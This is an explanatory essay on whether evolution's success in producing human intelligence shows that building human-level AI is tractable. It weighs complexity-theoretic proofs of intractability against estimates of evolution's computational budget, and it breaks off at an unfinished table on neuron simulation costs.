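# Could evolution's computational budget have paid for an intractable search?

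## The existence argument from evolution, and three ways to read it

Mutation and natural selection produced human intelligence from single-celled ancestors over about four billion years. Several philosophers and computer scientists take this as evidence that people who deliberately search for a mind have some hope of finding one, since an unguided process did. This is an existence argument because it rests on the existence of a single case.

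The argument also serves as a reply to a claim from computational complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) state in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that they have proved the creation of systems with human-like cognition to be "intrinsically computationally intractable". Roughly, they hold that the computation needed for the search grows so steeply that no learner could perform it. The obvious reply is that evolution found human brains. The strength of this reply depends on how much computation evolution used and whether it was likely to succeed.

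### The argument in Moravec and Chalmers

An early version of the existence argument appears in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec on why artificial intelligence needed far more computing power than it had. Moravec pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and squid developed large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates, since the ancestor they shared was a hydra-like animal with only a primitive net of nerves. The ancestors of birds split from ours about 300 million years ago, yet Moravec judged some birds to be as intelligent as the highest mammals, with brains that are built differently. He wrote that these examples should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", much as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people built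 aeroplanes.

The flight analogy supports less than Moravec concluded from it. Birds showed that flight was possible, but not what it would take to build an aeroplane. By Moravec's own account, no other species developed a culture comparable to ours, so the repeated cases he lists fall short of what is in dispute.

Moravec recognized that finding the best assembly of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. His solution was to work in stages, designing small subassemblies and then combining them. Effort is then exponential only in the size of each stage and proportional to the number of stages, apart from a small extra term for overall planning. For a device with 100 parts, each of two possible kinds, designing everything at once means searching 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, about 10³⁰. Designing it in ten stages of ten parts takes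 10 × 2¹⁰ tests, or 10,240, plus about a thousand more for planning. The saving depends on being able to judge each stage on its own. Moravec thought evolution had worked this way, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, but that sequence doesn't establish the size of each stage, on which the effort depends exponentially.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into two premises:

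1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If it did, then people can produce artificial intelligence of that level before long.

The conclusion is that such intelligence will come "before long", meaning within centuries, barring what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. The support for the second premise is that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce such intelligence much faster.

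Chalmers notes that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed intelligent intervention, some nonmechanical process, "an enormously complex history that we could never artificially duplicate", or an enormous amount of luck. To clarify the argument, he inserts "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. Anyone who credits extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept. But the insertion does not rule out a complex history, because a search can be enormously long and computationally demanding while still being mechanical and nonmiraculous. Someone can grant that evolution produced human intelligence through such a search and still deny that anybody else would have the resources to repeat it.

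Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues don't dispute the first premise, but their hardness result, if it holds, breaks the step from "evolution did it" to "we can". Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, divide that step into two inferences. The first is that because evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. The second is that what was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. The first fails if human beings are a freak accident. The second fails if evolution was always likely to succeed, but only by using more computation than engineers will ever have.

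### What "intractable" means

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the input size, *n*. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It is exponential if each unit added to *n* multiplies the number of steps by a constant, as with 2ⁿ.

| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
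|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves it, for every input, in polynomial time. At *n* = 10, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps finish in about the same time. At *n* = 100, a computer running a billion steps per second finishes the first in a thousandth of a second, but needs about 3,000 times the age of the universe for the second.

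Theorists usually can't prove that a problem is intractable, so they prove that it is at least as hard as other problems. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a child who has three crayons and wants to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The child can check a finished map quickly by looking along each border. Finding a colouring may take far longer, since *n* regions can be filled in 3ⁿ ways. Suppose a parent can quickly turn any scheduling problem into a map whose correct colouring quickly translates back into a workable timetable. A quick method for colouring maps would then also be a quick method for making timetables, so map colouring must be at least as hard as scheduling. Such translations exist. A problem is NP-hard if every problem with quickly checkable solutions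 can be translated into it in this way.

Most specialists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described as unsolved in late November.

Hardness results nearly always concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. Plenty of maps are trivial to colour, such as a row of regions in which each touches only the next. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) makes the same point in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm solves it when every clause contains at most two variables. The hardness of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that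 a particular formula is hard.

Evolution likewise solved one problem of one size, and never had to find a mind for every possible environment at every level of complexity. A single problem with a fixed answer can't be intractable in the formal sense, because a program that simply prints the answer solves it at once. The existence of human brains therefore doesn't refute any theorem about how the computation needed grows with problem size, nor can we use such a theorem to work out how much computation it took to find them. The problem Earth posed may have been an easy one of its kind, or a hard one that was small enough to solve anyway, just as a computer running a billion steps per second can finish 2⁵⁰ steps in 13 days.

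Rich and colleagues also argue that evolution is a randomised search, and that randomised searches face the same limits as other tractable computation. If so, a defender of hardness can't exempt human brains by saying that evolution is a natural process and not an algorithm.

### Search spaces, budgets and landscapes

A search space is the set of all candidates. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰ sequences ten letters long, or about a million. A bit is one halving of the space. Since a million is about 2²⁰, singling out one of these sequences takes 20 bits, two for each letter. Blind search tests candidates without using earlier results. In *N* trials, it can find a target of about log₂(*N*) bits, so 10 bits take about a thousand trials, 20 bits take about a million, and each additional bit doubles the number of trials needed.

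In evolution, a trial is one test of a new genotype, and each organism born supplies at most one. The budget is the total available to evolution, which researchers count in trials, generations or operations. They measure operations in FLOP, a unit borrowed from computing. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, while FLOPS, or FLOP/s, means such operations per second. The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed between the first neurons and human beings. Forecasters use it to bound the computation needed to produce human-level intelligence.

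The size of the budget depends heavily on when the count begins. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and life at least 3.5 billion. Nervous systems probably appeared some 600 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. A count that starts with the first cells includes immense numbers of microbes. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that what matters for intelligence is the structure of nervous systems, and note that this would drastically reduce the number of relevant trials.

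What evolution can find within a given computational budget depends on the fitness landscape, which assigns a reproductive success to every genotype and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. A toy genome of three sites, each either 0 or 1, has eight genotypes with three neighbours each. If fitness is the number of 1s, a population can go from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111, and selection preserves each step because it improves fitness. This is cumulative selection, in which the search keeps partial successes and builds on them. With the same fitness rule, a genome of 100 sites has 2¹⁰⁰ genotypes, yet about 500 random mutations, tried one at a time and kept only when they help, are enough on average to reach the genotype of all 1s.

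If 000 instead has a fitness of 2, 111 a fitness of 3, and everything in between a fitness of 1, then 000 is a local peak, fitter than all its neighbours but less fit than 111, and selection holds the population there. Changing the first site from 0 to 1 is harmful in 000 but beneficial in 011. Biologists call this dependence of a mutation's effect on the other mutations present epistasis. If every genotype except 111 has the same fitness, the landscape is a plateau, where mutations make no difference and selection gives no direction. The search is then blind again, and with 100 sites it takes something like 2¹⁰⁰ trials. The space and the target are the same as in the easy case. Shulman and Bostrom accordingly make the difficulty of finding intelligence depend on how far its landscape favours hill-climbing, which they count among the unknowns.

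### Three readings of evolution's success

Suppose evolution started again on a similar planet, with the same span of time and comparable populations but different accidents along the way.

On the tractable reading, evolution needed relatively little computation to find minds like ours, because a series of small improvements, each favored by selection, leads most of the way to them. The worst-case theorems, even if true, describe problems that evolution on Earth did not have to solve. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly" to evolution in roughly this sense, but admit that the suggestion is not yet an explanation. If this reading is right, a rerun of evolution would usually produce human-like minds, a much smaller biosphere would often produce them too, and somewhat more complex minds would require only somewhat more computation.

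On one reading, the search is exponential, but evolution's budget was large enough for the problem size that mattered. A rerun with the same budget would probably succeed again, but it would probably succeed if the search were tractable too, so a rerun alone can't distinguish the two readings. Changing the budget or the target can. In an invented example with a target of 100 bits and a budget of 2¹⁰⁰ blind trials, the chance of success is about 63 per cent. Cutting the budget to a thousandth, or adding ten bits to the target, lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If the computation required grew as *n*³ instead, going from 100 to 110 bits would increase it by about a third.

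On the lucky reading, evolution succeeded even though the search was expected to need far more computation than Earth could supply. If evolution were rerun, it would almost certainly produce nothing like us, though it might produce abundant bacteria and perhaps animals. One hard step, an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime, is enough to make this true. The NASA volume *Life In The Universe* notes that our existence shows that intelligent life can evolve, and that the critical point is how probable it was. Our existence is poor evidence on that point because of an observation selection effect. This is the bias that arises because observers can exist only where observers evolved.

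Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level intelligence, which develops on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. The reading in which evolution had enough computation for a hard search combines the second scenario's rough landscape with the first's reliable success. This is the awkward case for Chalmers's argument, because evolution would have produced intelligence mechanically and without a miracle, but engineers would still need either a comparable computational budget or a shortcut.

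Whether evolution's search was within its computational budget or succeeded by luck is a matter of degree, which depends on the ratio of that budget to the computation the search would be expected to need. Different readings may also fit different periods. The first cells could have been a fluke, even if primates then evolved easily from worms. In that case the fluke would matter little to engineers because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, they can run their machines on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

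## Proofs that finding a mind is a hard search

The claim that nobody can feasibly create a human-like mind rests on a theorem about an engineer who tries to reproduce human behaviour from examples using machine learning. Some of the researchers who proved it had earlier proved theorems about evolution, which bear more directly on how human minds arose.

### Learning a mind from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can freely sample examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

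In the formal version, called AI-by-Learning, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits and a behaviour is a string of *m* bits. A distribution *D* fixes how often each pairing of situation and behaviour turns up. For each situation, some subset *Bₛ* of the set *B* of all possible behaviours counts as human-like. Ingenia receives a whole number *K* and samples from *D*, and must find a program of length at most *K* whose algorithm *A* satisfies

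Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, so *A* must beat chance by ε(*n*). Ingenia's method need only produce such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be small, as long as they are non-negligible, meaning at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, this minimum is one in 10,000. If one of two possible behaviours is human-like, the program must then choose it 50.01 per cent of the time, and the method can fail to find such a program in 9,999 runs out of 10,000.

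The set-up also guarantees that a good enough program exists, and it allows every candidate program to run in polynomial time. Any hardness therefore comes from finding the mind rather than running it. This is the relevant case for evolution, since brains evidently run fast enough to be useful.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof works by translation, starting from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues admit is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to cognition. Someone can sample from a distribution that pairs *n*-bit strings with single bits, knows that one of two cases holds, and must work out which. Either an efficient program of size at most *k* predicts the single bit perfectly, or no such program predicts it with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1/2 and *n* =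 10,000, the extra term is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so in the second case every such program does almost no better than chance.

Telling perfection from coin-tossing sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, M. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give M the samples, treating the *n*-bit strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, with *K* = *k*.
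2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this a polynomial number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a δ(*n*) probability of finding one that beats chance. When δ(*n*) is one in a hundred, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. Repeated runs therefore almost always give the right answer, so a fast M would yield a fast randomised solution to an NP-hard problem. Specialists believe that no such solution exists, so they would conclude that no fast M exists, which is the Ingenia Theorem.

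Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and that any AI system built in the short run is at best a "decoy". They also reject piecemeal construction. If engineers could quickly approximate separate mental capacities and quickly join them, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. That would also exclude Moravec's route, in which small stages limit the computation needed.

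They do not discuss how human minds arose, and they mention evolution only when listing "claims of evolvability" among the things that formal models can help to assess. The theorem doesn't imply that evolution's search was hard, because evolution had a different task. Ingenia copies human behaviour from samples, whereas evolution had no such samples and worked only through differences in reproduction.

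### Which distribution the theorem covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, traces a more basic problem with the proof to the symbol *D*. When van Rooij and her colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might learn nothing from those contrived bit strings, just as a method that colours every map in an atlas might fail on maps that encode timetables. The first step of the translation would then fail.

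One could instead define AI-by-Learning as the task of learning from any distribution. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof would then be valid, but it would show only that some functions are not learnable, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a hierarchical structure that a learner can exploit.

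His *reductio ad absurdum* uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof still works if "image recognition in ImageNet" replaces "human-like intelligence", so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. A defender could exempt ImageNet because it is a problem of one fixed size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows with size, but the same reasoning would exempt human-like minds, since human brains and lives also have a fixed size.

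Guerzhoy considers whether a narrower theorem could succeed by picking out a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict. People can encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used once, and no learner without the key can predict the result. But other humans without the key can't predict it either, so it is no obstacle to building a human-like mind. To repair the proof, someone would have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and important, define "human-like" mathematically, and allow for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. A learner with the right bias might succeed where a blind search through programs would not. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to learn images easily because their structure suits images.

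Guerzhoy's objection means the proof doesn't show that human-like minds are hard to find. The objection doesn't show that they are easy to find either, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Both sides agree that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) restate the conclusion more strongly, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. They don't respond to Guerzhoy in the main text.

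The 2024 article also forecast that AI systems' "performance cannot scale up", but it has scaled up considerably. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. By late 2026 the best agents scored many times higher. Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that the theorem is about behaving like a person, which is different from completing such projects. But their forecast was also about performance, and that part was wrong.

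### Minds that are easy to run and hard to evolve

The theorems about evolution came out of a dispute over how people make decisions. On the classical account of rationality, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, but no fast method finds that action in every case. In three rival theories, the brain has an easier task. In the adaptive toolbox theory, people use simple rules of thumb, such as expecting the more famous tennis player to win. In massive modularity, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, such as one for detecting cheats, and each module uses limited information. In resource-rationality, people weigh the quality of a decision against the time and effort needed to reach it.

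All three theories credit evolution with building the machinery. Rich and colleagues object that this may only move the hard work from the brain to evolution. To test the suspicion, they define a problem called *C*-Architecture Adaptation, where *C* is a class of possible cognitive architectures. Its input consists of:

- a set *S* of situations and a set *A* of actions
- a perception function *p*, which turns each situation into a string of bits
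- an evaluation function *m*, which scores actions in a situation from 0 to 1
- the class of architectures, each of which maps perceptions to actions at some cost
- a minimum average score *v*, above zero, and a maximum cost *d*.

The task is to find an architecture *X* in the class that costs at most *d* and whose average score is high enough:

(1/|*S*|) × Σ *m*(*X*(*p*(*s*)), *s*) ≥ *v*, summing over all situations *s* in *S*.

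This allows *v* to be well below the best possible score. It also takes perception as fixed and given, which can only make evolution's search easier.

Rich and colleagues prove the problem hard by translating a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets into it. In that puzzle, a player receives a collection of triples and must choose some of them so that every element appears exactly once. With the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the solution is the first and last triples. With 90 elements and 300 triples, there are about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the 30 triples needed, and no known method is fast on every such puzzle. The translation turns each puzzle into an adaptation problem whose solution would reveal the puzzle's answer. Any fast method for adapting architectures could therefore be used to solve the puzzles quickly.

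| Theorem | Class of architectures | What defines it | Finding a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one class | Not tied to any theory of mind | NP-hard |
| 2 | Adaptive toolboxes | One fast rule for choosing actions, which ignores all but a few bits | NP-hard |
| 3 | Massively modular minds | Many rules, each of which ignores all but a few bits | NP-hard |
| 4 | Resource-rational minds | One fast rule, with costs that differ between architectures | NP-hard |
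| 5 | Classically rational minds | One rule that always picks the best action | Tractable |

Theorem 5 seems paradoxical because the mind that is hardest to run is the easiest to evolve. This happens because a single program works in every environment. It goes through all combinations of actions and possible situations and picks the action with the highest value. The program stays the same length however complicated the world is, so producing it takes a constant amount of work.

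But a constant can be enormous. If the shortest such program were 1,000 bits long, blind search would need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials to find it, and the problem would still count as tractable because that number doesn't grow with the input. The program might also run so slowly that a creature using it would starve before it finished. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that classical rationality could have been impossible to evolve for other reasons. Theorem 5 does show that a general-purpose problem-solver leaves evolution less to specify, which is why a learner may be easier to evolve than a mind with all its responses built in.

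### Toolboxes in a slowly changing world

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2017) first proved that adapting a toolbox to its environment is NP-hard, in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* and tested whether milder assumptions would remove the difficulty.

Their toolboxes contain decision lists. Each list checks cues in order and takes the action attached to the first one present, or a default action if none is. Another list chooses which of these to use. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. With ten actions and 40 possible events as cues, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. With 100 events there are about 2.9 × 10¹⁹⁸, so singling out one would take about 660 bits.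 As Rich and colleagues point out, the size of the search space alone doesn't prove that the search is hard, because some methods search exponentially large spaces efficiently. The toy genome of 100 sites had a space that could be searched this way.

The hardness proof starts from another problem, Dominating Set. An example is deciding whether *k* fire stations are enough for every town in a country either to have one or to border a town that does. This problem is NP-hard, and a fast method for adapting toolboxes would also solve it quickly.

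The problem stays NP-hard even when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist, so the difficulty doesn't come from hostile environments that lack one. Anyone can quickly check a proposed toolbox against the environment. A fast method that found a good toolbox whenever one existed would therefore also identify the environments without one, because its output there would fail the check.

Gradual change doesn't make the search easy in general either. Rich and colleagues start with a toolbox that suits its environment, then change the environment by one event, situation or action. Finding a toolbox for the changed environment is still NP-hard. If each small update were fast, one could build any environment piece by piece, updating the toolbox along the way, and so solve the original problem quickly. They conclude that a small change in the world can require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox,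 and that a search by small improvements can get stuck at a local peak. The result shows that the usual picture of minds evolving step by step with their surroundings can fail, but not that it usually does.

They also report that the result holds for any fixed minimum score above zero. This requirement is less lenient than it sounds. Suppose that there are only two actions and that in every situation at least one of them is satisfactory. An animal that always takes whichever action is satisfactory more often will score at least 50 per cent with almost no search. The two-action environments in the proof can therefore be hard at a threshold of, say, 10 per cent only if they include situations in which neither action is satisfactory. In such a world, 10 per cent may be close to the best available score.

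### Whether randomness helps

One objection is that evolution isn't an algorithm looking for a solution. Rich and colleagues agree that it has no goal, but they argue that the limits on tractable computation apply to randomised searches too, even when cultural evolution is included.

This rests on the conjecture that P = BPP, which they name in their 2019 paper. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can also toss coins, with only a small probability of error on each input. Most specialists believe that the two classes are the same, which would mean that coin-tossing never makes an intractable problem tractable. If they are the same and P differs from NP, no process of mutation and selection can quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem with reasonable probability.

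That limit applies to reliable methods. A randomised process can still do well on easy instances, and it can solve a hard one by luck. If a map of 50 regions can be correctly coloured with three colours, a random colouring has at least a 1 in 3⁵⁰ chance of being correct.

Rich and colleagues anticipate the objection that evolution could have just been lucky, and compare it to explaining a coin that lands tails 100 times in a row. A fair coin could do this, but nobody would accept "it was a fair coin" as the explanation, and people would want to know whether the coin could land any other way. They argue that an evolutionary explanation likewise has to describe a process that tends to produce the result. They add that one fluke would not be enough, because environments keep changing and toolboxes have to adapt.

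This is a reasonable demand of a theory of cognition, but it doesn't settle what happened, and they concede that "truly extraordinary luck" is possible. The coin is also an imperfect comparison, because no observation selection effect keeps us from seeing the times it lands heads.

### From the theorems to the history of life

The theorems on evolution are sound if the usual conjectures hold. Guerzhoy did not write about them, but a version of his objection applies. The evaluation function *m* can reward any action in any situation, so similar situations need not reward similar actions. Animals evolved in a world where running away works against both lions and leopards, so a response that evolved for one predator is useful against the other. An environment built to encode a puzzle about triples need not have such regularity.

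Rich and colleagues accept that unfortunate combinations of features may be producing their results. They see the purpose of the exercise as forcing theorists to say which features of the real world make adaptation feasible. They also report that plausible-looking changes to the problem usually leave it NP-hard. Anyone who says that the real world is easier therefore needs to give some explanation, but these results give no reason to believe that the environments on Earth were among the hard ones.

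The theorems also don't establish how much computation a hard case would take. If P differs from NP, NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time, but they don't necessarily need exponential time. An algorithm that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps isn't polynomial, yet at *n* = 100 it needs only about 2 × 10¹³ steps. A computer running a billion steps per second would finish in under six hours, compared with 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. Under a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, many NP-hard problems do take exponential time in the worst case. Anyone who compares evolution's computational budget with an exponential number of steps is relying on something like that hypothesis, and on the further assumption that evolution faced a case near the worst.

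Evolution also faced an easier problem than the one in the theorems. *C*-Architecture Adaptation fixes the environment in advance and requires a method that succeeds whatever that environment is. A lineage that can't cope with its surroundings may move, change its diet or die out while others survive, and human intelligence only required one lineage to succeed once.

The best evidence that real environments are easier than the worst case comes from other animals. The theorems aren't specific to human beings, and a wasp also needs behaviour that fits its surroundings. If evolution's actual problems resembled the hard instances, every well-adapted species would have needed separate luck. An observation selection effect might explain such luck among our own ancestors, but not among wasps. So the adaptation problems that evolution has solved repeatedly were probably not hard ones. This reasoning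 doesn't extend to the step from clever apes to human beings, because that happened only once.

The "friendly" world that Rich and colleagues suggest is one that tends to present solvable tasks. A simple case shows how it might do so. Suppose an animal can perceive 100 yes-or-no cues, and three of them would be enough to guide its behaviour if it knew which three. There are only 161,700 sets of three cues to try, and the best rule for each set is easy to find by choosing the action that scores best on average for each combination of cue values. If the animal needed 20 cues at once, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ sets. Exhaustive search therefore takes little computation in a world where a few cues carry most of the useful information, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

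Rich and colleagues would guess that evolution did not make all of cognition easy to run by design. They find it more plausible that evolution did part of this work and equipped minds to configure their own strategies for choosing actions.

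## How many organisms, generations and neural operations evolution had

Organisms, generations and neural operations measure different parts of evolution's budget. The number of organisms limits how many genotypes evolution could test. The number of generations limits how many times it could build on an earlier improvement. The number of neural operations measures how much computation animals' nervous systems did while natural selection was testing them. These totals are easy to confuse, especially since the best-known estimates, 10⁴⁰ organisms and 10⁴¹ neural operations, differ by only a factor of ten.

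### Organisms

In 2004 the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated, very roughly, that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom cite this estimate and note that Baum was arguing that evolution could not have searched the space of possible genomes by brute force. They also cite a 1998 census by Whitman and colleagues, who estimated that there are 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus). The low end of Baum's range must therefore be too low, because more prokaryotes are alive today than it allows for the whole history of life.

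Crockford and colleagues (2023), in *The geologic history of primary productivity*, estimated that 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells have lived so far, which is the top of Baum's range. They first estimated total primary production over Earth's history, meaning how much inorganic carbon plants, algae and some microbes have turned into living matter. They then converted that total into a number of cells using the present-day ratio of production to living cells. In Down To Earth's *A new study has looked at big questions*, the researchers compare this to estimating how many people exist from how much food they eat. The estimate assumes that the modern ratio held in the distant past. Not every cell is an organism, but single-celled microbes make up so much of the count that multicellular organisms hardly affect it.

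Even if 10⁴⁰ cells have lived, evolution ran far fewer trials than that, because most bacteria are exact copies of their parents. Roughly one division in several hundred introduces a mutation. Dividing the estimates of total cells by 300 gives between 3 × 10³⁶ and 3 × 10³⁷ cells with a new mutation, and many of those mutations had already occurred elsewhere.

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) gives a figure of about 5 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the letters of DNA, for everything now alive. This total is not a count of evolutionary trials, because copies of the same genotype add to it. A colony of a billion identical bacteria contains a billion times as much DNA as one bacterium but tests only one genotype.

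The number of trials is much smaller if only creatures with nervous systems count. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. To estimate evolution's computation, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals resembling nematodes, which are tiny worms, were alive at any moment during the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. If each worm lived for 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, the total would be 10³¹ lives. On these figures, only one organism in every hundred million to a billion was an animal.

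The evolution of humans from earlier apes involved far fewer trials still. Our ancestors split from those of gorillas about 10 million years ago, or about 400,000 generations of 25 years. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the human population before farming was under 10⁷. If that limit also held for the earlier apes, there were at most 4 × 10¹² adults over the whole period, and perhaps ten times as many births. Using 10⁴⁰ trials as the budget for this step therefore overstates it by a factor of about 10²⁶.

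Which number to use depends on whether we are counting all the chances evolution had to produce something like a human mind, or only the trials that led to us. The first count should include whales, parrots and octopuses, because they were evolving during the same 10 million years and one of those lineages might have produced such a mind instead.

### Generations

The estimate by Crockford and colleagues also implies an average generation time for microbes. If about 10³⁰ cells are alive at once, a total of 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells means the population has been replaced one billion to ten billion times. Over 3.5 billion years, that is one replacement every four months to three and a half years. Generation times vary widely around this average. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, which would give about 10¹⁴ generations over the same period, while microbes buried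 in deep sediment may go years without dividing.

Dividing the length of each stage by its generation time gives a rough count of the generations in the human line. The generation times below are round guesses, and those for the earliest ancestors are especially uncertain.

| Stage of the human line | Length | Generation time | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3 billion years | 1 day to 1 year | 3 × 10⁹ to 10¹² |
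| First nervous systems to the split from gorillas | 600 million years | 1 month to 5 years | 10⁸ to 7 × 10⁹ |
| Split from gorillas to the present | 10 million years | 25 years | 400,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* alone | 300,000 years | 25 years | 12,000 |

A larger population adds nothing to the last column. It tests more genotypes at the same time, which helps only up to a point. Suppose a particular mutation arises once in a billion births. It will appear about once every thousand generations in a population of a million, and about once per generation in a population of a billion. Increasing the population beyond a billion saves almost no time, because the mutation must still spread after it arises.

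A beneficial mutation takes about (2/*s*) × ln(*N*) generations to spread from a single carrier to nearly everyone, where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the mutation's advantage in reproduction. With an advantage of 1 per cent, that is about 1,800 generations in a population of 10,000 and about 3,700 in a population of 100 million. If each change had to finish spreading before the next could start, the 400,000 generations since the human lineage split from gorillas would allow only about 200 changes in a population of 10,000. Sex relaxes this limit considerably, because it combines mutations that arose in different individuals, so many can spread at once. But a mutation that helps only in combination with an earlier one gives no advantage until the earlier one has appeared.

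The AI researcher John Schulman made a related point about planets in a comment on Erdil's post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He wrote that doing *N* independent computations in parallel and selecting one is far less useful than doing one computation that is *N* times as long. The same largely applies to species on a single planet, because they rarely exchange genes. Octopuses and the ancestors of apes both count towards the total number of trials, but a useful mutation in one lineage did nothing for the other.

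### Neural operations

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to know how much computing power engineers would need to rerun evolution with genetic algorithms, programs that vary and select candidate designs. Most of that computing power usually goes to the fitness function, the test that decides which variants reproduce, and little goes to producing the variants. For intelligence, this test plausibly includes simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so they counted neurons instead of organisms.

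The estimate starts with about 10¹⁹ living insects, each assigned the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. This neuron count is deliberately generous because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, though an ant has about 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million. Adding a factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans before farming contributed fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, with under 10⁷ people and under 10¹¹ neurons each.

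To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The speed required is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × *c*, or 10³⁴ × *c*, where *c* is the number of FLOPS needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Shulman and Bostrom list several values for *c*, depending on how much detail the simulation includes. Multiplying each speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷, gives the total number of operations.

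| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
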